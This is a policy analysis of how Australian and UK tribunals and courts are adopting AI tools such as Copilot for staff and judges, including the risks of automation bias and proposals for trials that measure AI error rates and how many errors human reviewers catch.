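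Another concern in that case was the deputy president's use of a private email account instead of the old tribunal's system. The tribunal accepted that there was a public interest in confirming this breach of its standards for managing information. The breach didn't involve AI, but it suggests that a written rule may not be enough to keep members' work inside approved systems. Giving members a secure chat tool may help, because they would be less likely to use a public chatbot on their phones.

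Staff licences could also let AI influence decisions indirectly. The exchanges in the freedom of information case concerned research, proofreading and editing, and included a summary of a report. An associate with full Copilot could do much of this with AI and send the result to the member, who might not know how the associate had produced it. Kyrou says it is obviously important that judges know about and can control the material their staff give them. The code binds the member but not the associate, so the tribunal needs either a matching rule for associates or a requirement that they tell the member when they use AI.

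### Mandatory training that leaves out members

In February 2025 the tribunal was developing mandatory training in the safe use of AI for members, staff, contractors and consultants. A year later it reported that the training was ready, but listed only staff, contractors and consultants. The June 2026 version also omitted members, and the tracker reports no change in December.

There may be a good reason for leaving members out, since they hold independent office and a course named *AI in Government: Unlocking Innovation with Accountability* might not suit people who review what the government does. The president could arrange separate training for them. The tribunal also says it regularly advises members on the limits of AI use and that its technology group can help them. In the corporate plan, it promises targeted training for members, though not specifically in AI.

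Kyrou's speech makes it less likely that members had an equivalent course by mid-2026. He said nobody had yet developed comprehensive AI training programmes for Australian judges and tribunal members, and that their understanding of AI varied. Unless that changed in the following months, members got a chat tool without the training staff had to complete.

Members arguably need training more than most staff. A staff member who gets bad meeting notes can usually ask a colleague what happened, but a member who asks a chatbot about an area of law she doesn't know may have no reason to doubt a confident answer. She should at least learn that a chatbot may confirm a false statement when asked to check it, and see examples of questions that would break the code. An hour of practice with invented cases would probably teach this better than a general course. The tribunal could make that session a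 condition of access to the tool.

### The Federal Court's trials

The Federal Court also began cautiously. Kyrou describes small, limited trials of personal productivity tools in its corporate services to assess possible future uses. Court staff also use Copilot to transcribe and summarise internal meetings. In the April 2026 statement reproduced in ANU Cybernetics' *Federal Court of Australia*, the court's corporate body said that it used AI only for workplace productivity, and not for decision-making, service delivery or in any way that could significantly affect the public.

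By October it was testing more ambitious uses. According to the APS AI Tracker's *Federal Court of Australia*, it disclosed trials and proofs of concept (early tests of whether an idea works) for uses that would fall under "decision making and administrative action" and service delivery once implemented. It also changed its assurance about effects on the public to say that it does not "currently" use AI in such ways.

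The statement covers only the body that provides corporate services to the Federal Court, the Federal Circuit and Family Court and the National Native Title Tribunal. It excludes how judges and tribunal members decide cases, so it doesn't mean that the court is testing an AI judge. "Administrative action" could be as simple as checking whether a form is complete. The chief justice's idea of turning unrepresented people's material into a clear chronology might count as service delivery, but the tracker does not identify the projects.

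The court's disclosure is more informative than the tribunal's about what kind of use its trials could lead to. The tribunal names more of its tools and explains more fully who approves them. It also rules out AI in review decisions in the same document, whereas the court's statement leaves judging to other rules. Neither statement gives much indication of whether trials use real files, which is what matters most to a person with a case. The court describes a trial as coming before use, but if the trial includes a real application, a mistake can already affect the applicant.

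The Fair Work Commission, another Australian tribunal, already uses AI in its workplace cases. It disclosed in October 2026 that AI supports the first assessment of enterprise agreements, which set pay and conditions for groups of employees. The tool identifies and categorises matters for staff to consider, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*. An internal AI Assessment Committee approves such projects, monitors the tools after they go live and keeps a register. The Commission still forbids using generative AI to make decisions under its governing Acts.

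The Administrative Review Tribunal could take a similar step without lifting its ban on AI in review decisions. Copilot or a tool like it might sort new benefit appeals into simple and complex ones for registry staff. If it classed the café worker's case as simple, she might get a shorter hearing with less time to explain her shifts. The tribunal would then have to decide whether sorting appeals is one of the operational decisions for which it has ruled out AI.

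## How UK tribunals are testing AI with judges

In the UK, judges in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal use AI on appeals they are about to decide, whereas Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal gives AI mainly to its staff. The UK judges hear challenges to decisions by the Home Office, the country's interior ministry. Many appellants have asked for asylum and say they will face persecution if they have to go home.

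The judges have official approval to use a restricted version of Copilot to prepare for hearings and write decisions, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. Their training encourages them to have it produce:

- an outline of the case
- an index of each side's evidence
- a summary of the bundle, with a timeline of events
- a list of the issues in dispute, which can also go into a decision template
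- comments on how fully a draft decision deals with the evidence and arguments, including anything it leaves out

Lord Justice Dingemans, the Senior President of Tribunals, explains in a training video how to use the tool with a decision tree, a branching series of set questions. The tool then summarises matters such as anonymity, the background, the witness statements and the arguments. Dingemans expects these summaries to help judges prepare better for hearings. They may also help after hearings, since judges must deliver their decisions within two weeks.

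The judges may not use AI for analysis, and they alone are responsible for the decision. But the tool can't check a draft for omissions without making some assessment of what matters in the case. The Australian code forbids this kind of check, and the judiciary's 2025 guidance for UK judges doesn't mention it, so the immigration judges' training goes further than the published rules.

The check may also be less independent than it seems. If the tool compares the draft with its own earlier summaries rather than the documents, it can't detect anything the summaries left out.

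### Two accounts of the tool

HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs these tribunals, described a much narrower tool in its reply to the criticism in Eastern Eye. It said the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate, and that AI does not help analyse or weigh evidence or arguments.

The two accounts may be about different tools. New Law Journal reports that Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, said judges have two secure systems, Copilot and one developed in-house by HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice. HMCTS may have been describing the in-house system, while the training materials concern Copilot. If so, its reply doesn't address the outlines, issue lists and templates.

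The in-house work also goes beyond transcription. *Our Work*, by the ministry's Justice AI Unit, describes a pilot of Justice Transcribe, a tool that turns what people say at hearings into "structured case notes and hearing documents". Unlike a transcript, which should contain everything a witness said, a case note contains only what a person or the software selected.

The newspaper, by contrast, describes judges using chatbots "to draft legal rulings", which suggests that AI writes the arguments for or against the appellant. None of the uses it lists go that far, although filling in a template is a kind of drafting.

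### From a transcription pilot to Copilot

HMCTS started with a more limited experiment in one chamber. It ran a 12-week pilot to test whether AI transcripts of hearings and spoken rulings could help immigration judges prepare and write decisions, as Legal Futures' *From dispute resolution to listing* reported. HMCTS finished the pilot at the start of 2025, and the ministry later described the result as "strong accuracy", according to Solicitor News.

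That phrase means little without an error rate, particularly in this chamber. Sargeant notes that speech recognition can produce words nobody said and may be less accurate with some accents and dialects. Many asylum appellants speak English as a second language or use an interpreter, so the software might transcribe them less accurately than it transcribes lawyers.

Judges gained access to Copilot Chat in April 2025. The judiciary announced this in updated guidance, which Local Government Lawyer covered in *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*. In July the Ministry of Justice published its AI Action Plan for Justice, a three-year strategy. Law Gazette lists the plan's priorities as embedding AI across the justice system, setting up the Justice AI Unit, and investing in staff and in partnerships with legal firms and regulators. In the plan, the ministry called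 early findings from the transcription pilot "encouraging" but said any expansion would depend on funding.

By January 2026, transcription in the immigration chamber was one of 15 "AI Exemplar" projects across government. In *Criminal Proceedings*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sackman (2026) explained that before expanding it, HMCTS would have to define the transcripts' status as evidence and ensure that people review them. That status could decide an appeal. If the transcript records the appellant as saying he fled in May and the judge's notes have March, the next court needs to know which record counts.

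In February David Lammy, the justice secretary, announced a trial of J-AI, an assistant to help judges schedule cases. He said a national rollout would begin "as soon as possible" if the pilot succeeded, Computer Weekly reported. In June the Ministry of Justice announced a trial of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. Scottish Legal News reported that these would analyse case material and do legal research. Immigration judges are not allowed to use AI for analysis, so either the Crown Court trial allows more or the ministry is using "analyse" to mean something more limited, such as sorting and summarising.

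HMCTS (2026) described its own approach more cautiously, promising in an outline of its adoption plan to "test, learn, then grow". It named four uses it was exploring: transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation. Writing on behalf of HMCTS in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*, O'Reilly (2026) said that it tests, reviews and monitors every tool before and after introducing it. He added that AI "may, in the future, assist with certain aspects of judicial decision-making", but not replace the judge in the final determination. Immigration judges who fill in decision templates from an AI list of issues arguably already receive such assistance.

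### What the October 2026 statement requires

On 9 October 2026, eighteen months after judges got Copilot Chat, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its rules for adopting AI, the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The statement guides senior judges who work with HMCTS and the ministry on pilots, training and governance. It complements the guidance for individual judges, which still applies.

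The statement allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. According to a summary in Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. The judge remains fully accountable, and Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the rule that the responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work.

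Pilots take place in controlled settings and begin with lower-risk uses. So far they have covered summaries, transcription, redaction, accessible language, chronologies, document analysis and administrative work. They have also tested how reliable the tools are, how much human checking they need, what safeguards everyday use would require and how to handle sensitive material. The label "lower-risk" understates the risk of some of these uses, since the Council of Europe's advisers would let a court use AI to summarise procedural documents only in the third phase of adoption, after it had evaluated simpler uses.

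The lessons from the pilots shaped the statement, but they would be even more useful with numbers. For example, a judge who knew that a typical AI chronology takes twenty minutes to check and contains two wrong dates could decide whether to use one. However, Sargeant found no published evaluation of any tool that HMCTS was piloting in mid-2026.

Approved tools must keep data in the UK, meet a business standard of data protection and have no access to the web. Turning off web access reduces the risk of leaks and stops the tool from adding material that neither side has seen. It also means the tool has no information about very recent events, such as the fall of a government, unless a document in the bundle mentions them. This matters in appeals about whether a country is safe.

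A central steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI is responsible for oversight. It assesses legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use goes ahead. People can also raise concerns through the group. Assessing each new use is valuable because approval to summarise bundles with Copilot should not automatically extend to listing the disputed issues.

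A judge in charge brings legal expertise that the Australian tribunal's technology officials may lack, and is more independent of the Home Office, which is a party to every asylum appeal. But a judge who leads the group is likely to be enthusiastic about AI. Birss, who issued the statement as lead judge, uses Copilot to check his own drafts. Rose reported that Birss would become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, in November. The group would be stronger if it included someone whose job was to argue for stopping a pilot.

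The Judicial College, which trains judges, will provide sessions, guidance and recorded materials. The judiciary will keep reviewing its approach as the technology develops and as pilots or everyday use reveal new risks.

### The backlog and the case for speed

In spring 2026 a record 104,400 asylum appeals were waiting, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. If AI saved a judge one hour on each appeal, it would save a year's work for about 70 judges, at 1,500 hours each. If checking the output took half an hour per appeal, half of that saving would disappear. The backlog would shrink only if the tribunal used the time saved to hold more hearings, which need courtrooms, interpreters and lawyers as well as judges.

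Delay itself causes harm. A refugee who will eventually win his case may be unable to plan his life or bring his family to safety while he waits. In May 2026, Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls, argued that AI would speed up judicial work and deliver justice at a more proportionate cost (extract in Inner Temple Library, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026).

The Administrative Justice Council, an advisory body on tribunals and official decisions, also wants tribunals to use more AI. In *Digital Reform and the Tribunal User Experience in the Modernised Tribunal Service* (2026), its working group calls AI a natural extension of the digital reforms that ended in March 2025 and suggests using it for triage, document review, managing evidence and scheduling. The group also sees tribunals as well placed to lead cooperation between departments, because so many public services depend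 on their rulings.

The Council's support has limits. According to Legal Futures' *Introducing AI "should be next phase of tribunal reform"*, the report envisages systems that flag case law or procedural rules to help judges in "routine, low-risk matters", with ethical oversight. Extending the time to file a document might qualify, but an asylum appeal rarely would, because a wrong refusal can return someone to imprisonment in the country they fled.

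The working group interviewed judges, tribunal staff, departments and advisers but no appellants, and it acknowledges that it missed the experience of people without a representative. Immigration appeals are particularly hard for these people. EIN, an information service on immigration law, reported that many struggled to upload documents, structure their evidence or respond to the Home Office's reasons for refusal. AI might help them put their papers in order, but they have no lawyer to notice if it leaves out their best point.

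The government has also proposed a body of non-judges to hear asylum appeals. Lawyers criticised the proposal in July 2026, and one legal director warned of more errors and delays (So, 2026, *Lawyers slam UK government's pitch to establish a non-judge body*). The judiciary's safeguards depend on a judge who reviews every AI output and takes responsibility for it, so a new body would need its own version of them.

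### What the critics object to

Eastern Eye cites barristers and AI experts who say that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring for errors before the justice system deploys them widely. Their concern is a good reason to test a tool thoroughly, but it gets weaker as models improve. It also applies more to rollout than to a well-monitored trial.

Forged evidence is another reason for judges to keep reading the documents themselves. In October 2026 the Upper Tribunal warned that material made with AI could pose "an existential threat to the integrity of the immigration appeal system" (Rose, 2026, *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*). A summary can accurately report that a police summons orders the appellant to appear on 4 June, but it probably won't mention that the stamp is blurred or that two letters from different towns have the same spelling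 mistakes.

The concern about steering is different, because it would remain even if every line the tool wrote were true.

### How a list of issues can steer a judge

Suppose a man says the police in his country detained him for joining protests. The Home Office refused him asylum because he gave two different dates for the arrest and because, in its view, he could live safely in another city. He has no lawyer. From the refusal letter and his reply, Copilot lists two issues:

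1. Is his account of the arrest true?
2. Could he live safely elsewhere in the country?

Both belong on the list. But he also said in his asylum interview, on page 212 of the bundle, that the police had come for his brother a month after he left. That suggests the police are still looking for the family, perhaps in other cities too. Nobody has argued this point, so it isn't in dispute and doesn't appear on the list.

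The judge prepares questions about the dates and the city, and nobody asks about the brother at the hearing. The template has a heading for each of the two issues, and she writes a careful section under both. She then asks the tool whether her draft leaves anything out. It compares the draft with summaries built around the same two issues and finds nothing missing. The list, the template and the final check match because they all come from the same first reading of the file.

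The judge in this example hears the man, weighs what he says, decides alone and writes her own reasons. She could honestly state that AI did not assess the evidence, even though it influenced which evidence she assessed.

A better model might well find the brother, but any list short enough to be useful leaves something out.

The order of a template's headings can also influence the judge. If the appellant's credibility comes before the medical report on his scars, the judge may make up her mind about the two dates before she considers the injuries that support his story. She can also keep the template's text without any effort, but to delete a heading she has to decide that the tool was wrong.

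The problem can begin before the appeal. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the Home Office uses a generative AI tool to summarise cases in every asylum decision. If that summary omits the brother, the refusal letter is likely to omit him too. The tribunal's tool then draws its list of issues partly from that letter.

A serious answer to these concerns is that judges have never started from scratch. The refusal letter frames the case, lawyers write their own lists of issues, and tribunals used templates long before AI. A tired judge with 500 pages to read in a morning could easily miss page 212 without the tool, and in some appeals the tool will catch a point that she would have overlooked.

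But when a lawyer lists the issues, the other side can read the list and object, and the judge knows whose interests the lawyer serves. An AI list on the judge's screen looks neutral, and the parties may not know it exists, so they may be unable to object to it.

How much the tool's list of issues steers the judge probably depends mostly on when she reads it. She can check her own list against it if she has already read the bundle and written down the issues herself, but if she starts with the tool's list, she reads the bundle looking for evidence on its two questions. Dingemans argues for the tool on the grounds that judges come to the hearing with the work already done, which suggests starting with the tool's list.

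The rule that judges must verify every output also works better for some tasks than for others. A judge can check an index by opening the pages, and a date in a timeline by finding the document it came from. But no single page of the bundle lists all the issues, so to check that a list of them is complete, she has to work them out herself, which is the task the tool was meant to shorten.

### Seven other tools, and Scotland's limit

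Sargeant mapped AI tools across the UK justice system in 2026 and listed seven with HMCTS as the main developer:

- **Live:** ListAssist, which schedules hearings, and an eDiscovery tool for reviewing documents.
- **In pilot:** transcription, processing of court forms, and a "knowledge assistant" for legal research.
- **Exploratory:** a case management tool and document anonymisation.

This is roughly the pattern that a cautious plan would produce. Neither of the live tools writes anything for a judge.

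Copilot does not appear on this list. The nearest entry in Sargeant's wider map is "Secure AI Assistants", which she lists under the Ministry of Justice and counts as live. That status fits, because judges in every court and tribunal that HMCTS runs can use Copilot Chat. A trial normally gives a few people a tool for a limited time to find out whether others should have it. Copilot Chat was released to judges generally first, and the judiciary is now testing what they should do with it.

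The Nuffield Foundation's *Using AI in administrative tribunals* says government bodies and the judiciary are in "the earliest stages" of planning for AI in tribunals, with little evidence to go on. Its two researchers plan to interview 30 to 40 tribunal users, advisers, administrators and judges about possible uses over the next decade. Some of those uses will already be familiar to the immigration judges.

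Scotland has taken a stricter position. In April 2025, the same month judges elsewhere got Copilot Chat, the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service said it was neither using nor considering AI for any form of judicial decision-making. Sargeant reports that this covers Scotland's courts, its devolved tribunals and the Office of the Public Guardian, which supervises people who manage the affairs of adults who can't do so themselves. The service does use AI for supporting tasks, with tools in operation for transcription and for extracting data from writs, the documents that start a court case.

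The Scottish position describes current plans, which the service could change. It also doesn't cover every case heard in Scotland. Immigration is not devolved, so an asylum appeal in Glasgow goes to the same UK-wide tribunal as one in Birmingham.

### Live appeals or office work

Australia's staff trial and the UK's use of AI on live appeals can answer different questions. A tribunal that gives Copilot to its finance team can learn whether the software leaks documents, whether people like it and how much training they need. Only a trial with people who decide cases can show whether a decision-maker who starts from an AI-generated list overlooks a detail in the file, such as a brother mentioned on page 212.

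Using the tool on live appeals doesn't automatically show it either. If judges only report that they finish sooner and feel better prepared, the judge in the example will report the same. To find her mistake, someone else would have to read the same bundle without the tool and compare the results. That uses the judicial time the tool is meant to save, so an overstretched tribunal has a strong incentive to skip this check.

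The risk also falls on different people. An employee can correct Copilot's mistakes in the notes of a staff meeting, but if Copilot leads an immigration judge to miss something, the appellant may be removed from the UK before anyone finds out. That would be harder to put right than the loss to the café worker in Melbourne, who could get her money back. If an unnoticed omission changed the result in only one appeal in a thousand, about 100 people in the present backlog would get the wrong decision.

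The UK has done better than Australia on training. Its immigration judges have been taught specifically which tasks to give the AI tool and which to keep for themselves. Members of the Australian tribunal have a chat tool but aren't on the list of people who must take the tribunal's AI course.

The UK tribunals could preserve that advantage and put fewer appellants at risk by dividing the tasks between live and decided appeals. Judges could keep using transcription and indexes in live appeals, where they can check the output against the recording or the original page. They could try out issue lists, templates and checks for omissions on appeals that other judges have already decided, until the steering group knows how often the tool leads them to overlook something important.

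## Measuring the tool's errors and whether the human check catches them

Every rule that allows judges or tribunal members to use AI on a case relies on them to catch the AI's mistakes. A trial can measure how often the tool makes mistakes, whether the people using it catch them, how much time it saves once they have checked its output, and whether these results differ between groups of applicants. A tribunal needs all four measurements, because a good result on one can come from a bad result on another. For example, a judge who stops checking the output will save more time but miss the tool's mistakes.

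Before a tribunal can count the tool's mistakes, someone has to decide what a correct summary would contain. Two experienced members could read each closed file without AI and list every fact that might affect the outcome. The tribunal could then compare the tool's summary with their lists and sort the mistakes into inventions, omissions and distortions. An invention adds something that isn't in the file, such as a payslip. An omission leaves out something that is in the file, and a distortion changes it, for example by giving the wrong date for a payment. The tribunal should count each type separately because some are harder to catch than others. A member who looks for an invented payslip will discover that it isn't there, but nothing in the summary would prompt her to look for an omitted one.

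### From the tool's errors to wrong decisions

The share of cases in which an error remains after human review is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people miss. For example, a hypothetical tool with a 5% error rate would produce 500 faulty summaries in 10,000 cases. If members caught 90% of them, 50 would remain, but if they caught only 40%, 300 would remain, six times as many.

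A more accurate tool can therefore lead to more uncaught errors. If the error rate falls to 1%, the tool produces only 100 faulty summaries, but if members now trust it and catch only 40% of them, 60 get through. That is more than careful members missed when the error rate was five times as high. Not every uncaught error changes the result of a case, so the tribunal also needs to estimate how many do.

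A test with no errors only puts an upper limit on the tool's error rate. If the tool makes an error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the usual upper limit at 95% confidence. Fifty cases without an error rule out only rates above about 6%. A tool with a true rate of 2% would produce no errors in 50 cases more than a third of the time. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tribunal needs about 300 cases without an error, and a single error among them would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

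Measuring how many errors members catch takes even more cases, because only the cases with errors can be used. At a 5% error rate, 200 cases contain about ten errors. If members catch nine of the ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to over 99%.

Error rates also go out of date, and they depend on what counts as an error. Sargeant describes a test by Magesh and colleagues, published in 2025, in which three commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The company behind the worst performer replied that its product was roughly 90% accurate. Models have improved a lot since then, but updates can also make a tool worse. A tribunal should therefore keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the model.

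### What people miss without AI

Judges also make mistakes when they work without AI. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested a language model on a case that professional judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Klerman and Spamann. The model reached the legally correct outcome every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported a similar pattern, in which the model followed precedent more accurately than judges and behaved much like a group of law students.

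*Judge AI* leaves open whether this makes the model a better judge. Some of the judges may have departed from the rule because they thought it produced a bad result. The experiments also supplied all the materials a judge would need, so they don't show how well anyone finds a decisive fact in a 500-page bundle. They are still a good reason not to compare AI with a judge who never errs.

The comparison can change the verdict on a tool. Suppose judges who read asylum bundles without AI overlook a decisive fact, such as the police visit to the appellant's brother on page 212, in 15% of appeals. The tool omits such a fact from its summary in 5% of appeals, and judges then miss it 40% of the time. When the summary includes the fact, they miss it only 3% of the time. With the tool, they would overlook it in about 5% of appeals:

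(0.05 × 0.40) + (0.95 × 0.03) = 0.0485

The judges in this example rely on the tool too much whenever it fails, yet they overlook the fact only a third as often as before. If they had overlooked it in only 4% of appeals without AI, the same tool would have made them slightly worse.

An average like this can still hide repeated errors. Different judges overlook different things, so a second judge on appeal has a fair chance of noticing what the first one missed. But a tool may leave out the same kind of fact in every file, and if the second judge uses the same tool, the appeal may not catch the omission.

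### How professionals respond to wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For a judge, repeating an invented date is an error of commission, and never learning about the brother is an error of omission.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

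| Experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. They also had all the evidence they needed to catch the error in front of them, while a judge who reads a faulty summary may have to search hundreds of pages. On the other hand, the AI system was simulated, the readers weren't treating real patients, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases. A judge also usually holds a hearing, at which the appellant may mention what the summary left out.

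*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), but wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were alone. Junior staff and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong advice, and people deferred more when the advice was harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they liked AI more.

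*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who earn money by completing small tasks quickly and had no stake in the result. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker bias or none. That is encouraging for judges, who know their subject and care about getting it right. But the radiologists were also experts, and their task closely resembled their job. Judges with a record backlog may also feel pressure to work quickly, as the online workers did.

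People can also err by rejecting good advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found such distrust, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. A trial should therefore count the correct suggestions that judges reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

Experiments on legal work suggest that AI helps weaker performers most. Sargeant reports that in a 2025 study by Choi and Schwarcz, the lowest-performing American law students gained about 45 percentile points on essay questions when they used GPT-4, while the best students lost about 20. Judges are probably more like the best students. But in a newer trial with 137 law students and better tools, AI improved work quality on at least four of six tasks, so older models may partly explain the harm to strong performers.

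The form of help also matters. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 American law students AI highlighting in the original text, an AI summary, or no help. Highlighting cut their time by 30% with no loss of quality, while summaries made no measurable difference. A tribunal could easily include highlighting in a trial. With highlighting, the judge still works from the original document, so she has a better chance of noticing what the tool failed to mark.

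### The Home Office pilots

The most relevant British figures come from the stage before an asylum appeal. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools that its caseworkers tried between May and December 2024. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's notes on conditions in other countries and summarises the results.

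| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Accuracy | Specialists removed 9% of summaries | Users found the information sufficient for 82% of queries |
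| Users' confidence | 23% not fully confident in the summaries | 79% confident in the tool's accuracy |

The saving of 23 minutes implies that caseworkers spent about 49 minutes on a transcript instead of 72. This estimate is better than most because the trial had a comparison group. However, the Home Office chose offices that were available and did not randomise who got the tool, so the two groups may have differed in speed from the start. The caseworkers also recorded their own times.

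In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This was a sensible way to protect applicants, but it meant the pilot couldn't show whether caseworkers would have caught those errors. Without the specialists, about 900 faulty summaries would reach caseworkers for every 10,000 interviews. If caseworkers caught 40% of them, about 540 would go unnoticed. The real error rate may also be higher than 9%, since the specialists could have missed some errors.

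The 23-minute saving per case also leaves out the specialists' time. If they needed 20 minutes to check a summary, the department would save only three minutes per case. If it stopped using them after the pilot, it would save the full 23 minutes but lose the only check shown to catch errors.

The department also assessed the quality of a sample of decisions, and a similar share passed in both groups. No decision failed for a reason related to the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but caseworkers had worked only with summaries that specialists had approved.

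To check for over-reliance, the Home Office interviewed 11 users of the summaries, and none felt that the tool had influenced their decisions. But caseworkers who had been influenced without noticing would have said the same. Some interviewees also complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple. This made the summaries harder to check, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

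The department recommended fixing the limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools continuously and evaluating them fully afterwards. In *Asylum*, a minister's answer to Parliament, Norris (2025) said that every asylum caseworker now had access to the policy search and that the Home Office planned to roll out the summaries in the new year. When an MP asked in April 2026 how the department was monitoring the tools, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, stressed that caseworkers cannot use the summariser to decide a claim. This answer describes the tool's design, which doesn't show how carefully caseworkers read.

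The Home Office refused a request for further information about the evaluation. The regulator, the ICO, upheld the refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) because the information related to developing policy or the department had received it in confidence.

### Copilot at the business department

Tribunals in Australia and the UK use Copilot, so the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is useful even though nobody in the pilot decided appeals. The department issued 1,000 licences from October to December 2024. Three hundred people kept a usable diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

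The department then corrected these estimates in a way that other trials should copy. If someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time as lost. The average saving on summarising research fell from 1.6 hours to 0.8, and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. A judge who asks for a chronology, finds it useless and makes her own has also lost time, although a survey might record that the tool produced a chronology in seconds.

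The department also watched 11 people work, and an analyst who didn't know which of them had Copilot marked the results out of five. The three people who used Copilot to summarise reports took about 13 minutes and scored 4 for accuracy. The two without it took about 42 minutes and scored 2.5. For presentation slides, Copilot users were nearly eight minutes faster but scored 1.5 for accuracy, against 5 for the others. With spreadsheets, Copilot users were slower and less accurate. The groups were far too small to support firm conclusions, but the slide results show why a trial should measure accuracy as well as time.

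The pilot provides less evidence on how well people catch errors. Of those who kept a diary, 22% said they had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, and 43% said they hadn't. The 43% would include anyone who believed every false statement they saw. Some users admitted that they might not check an output thoroughly if they didn't plan to share it. A summary that a judge uses to prepare for a hearing is that kind of output, since usually nobody else sees it.

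The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity. Sargeant calls this the strongest UK evidence of a gap between faster tasks and a more productive organisation. The evidence is weaker than this description suggests, because the Department for Business and Trade says that productivity gains were not a key aim and that it collected little data on them. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026), which pays most British benefits, ran a much larger trial with 3,549 staff and surveyed people without Copilot for comparison. Its evaluation also relied on surveys and interviews.

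There is better evidence that checking can use up the time saved. Sargeant describes a pilot in which Hertfordshire police used AI to write witness statements. The statements contained invented material and read poorly, and correcting them took so long that officers saved no time. Managers can also use up the time saved by expecting more work. Some social workers who used AI transcription told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that their managers began to expect longer and more detailed assessments. A tribunal could similarly list more hearings, which would leave its judges less time for checking.

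### Forty-five tools and seven evaluations

Sargeant found 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system in July 2026, and only seven had a public evaluation. Of the 27 tools in live use, 22 had none. Three of the seven evaluations were by government bodies assessing their own tools, one was paid for by a vendor, and three were academic.

None of the evaluations of tools in use examined whether human oversight works. Developers described 17 of the 45 tools as including human review and ten as not including it, and gave no clear answer for the rest. Sargeant points out that even a clear description shows only what the developer intended. She also found no study of how AI affected the people whose cases it helped to process.

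Sargeant acknowledges that unpublished evaluations may exist. The judiciary says its own pilots tested how much human checking the tools need, so it may know more than the public does. But an appellant can't use an unpublished result to question a tool, and other tribunals can't learn from it.

The shortage extends beyond Britain and beyond generative AI. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes field experiments on automated decision systems as still at an early stage, with few of high quality. The Ministry of Justice has said that small samples, poor data and ethical constraints make rigorous trials difficult in its field. These obstacles are real in live cases but much smaller if the tribunal uses cases it has already decided.

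### A trial with planted errors

The quickest way to measure whether judges catch errors is to plant some. A tribunal could have the tool summarise 100 closed appeals. The tribunal would correct any mistakes it finds in the summaries, then put one important error into each of 50 of them, using a mix of inventions, omissions and distortions. Twenty judges who have never seen these appeals would each get ten files, five of them with a planted error, and prepare as if for a real hearing.

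This gives 200 readings, of which 100 contain an error. If the judges caught 60 of the errors, the tribunal could be fairly confident that the true catch rate lay between 50% and 70%. Finding 100 natural errors at a 5% error rate would take about 2,000 readings. At two hours per file, the test with planted errors would take 400 hours, or about a quarter of one judge's working year. A second group of judges should read the same files without summaries, to show what people miss without AI. That would double the time required, which is still small for a tribunal with more than 100,000 appeals waiting.

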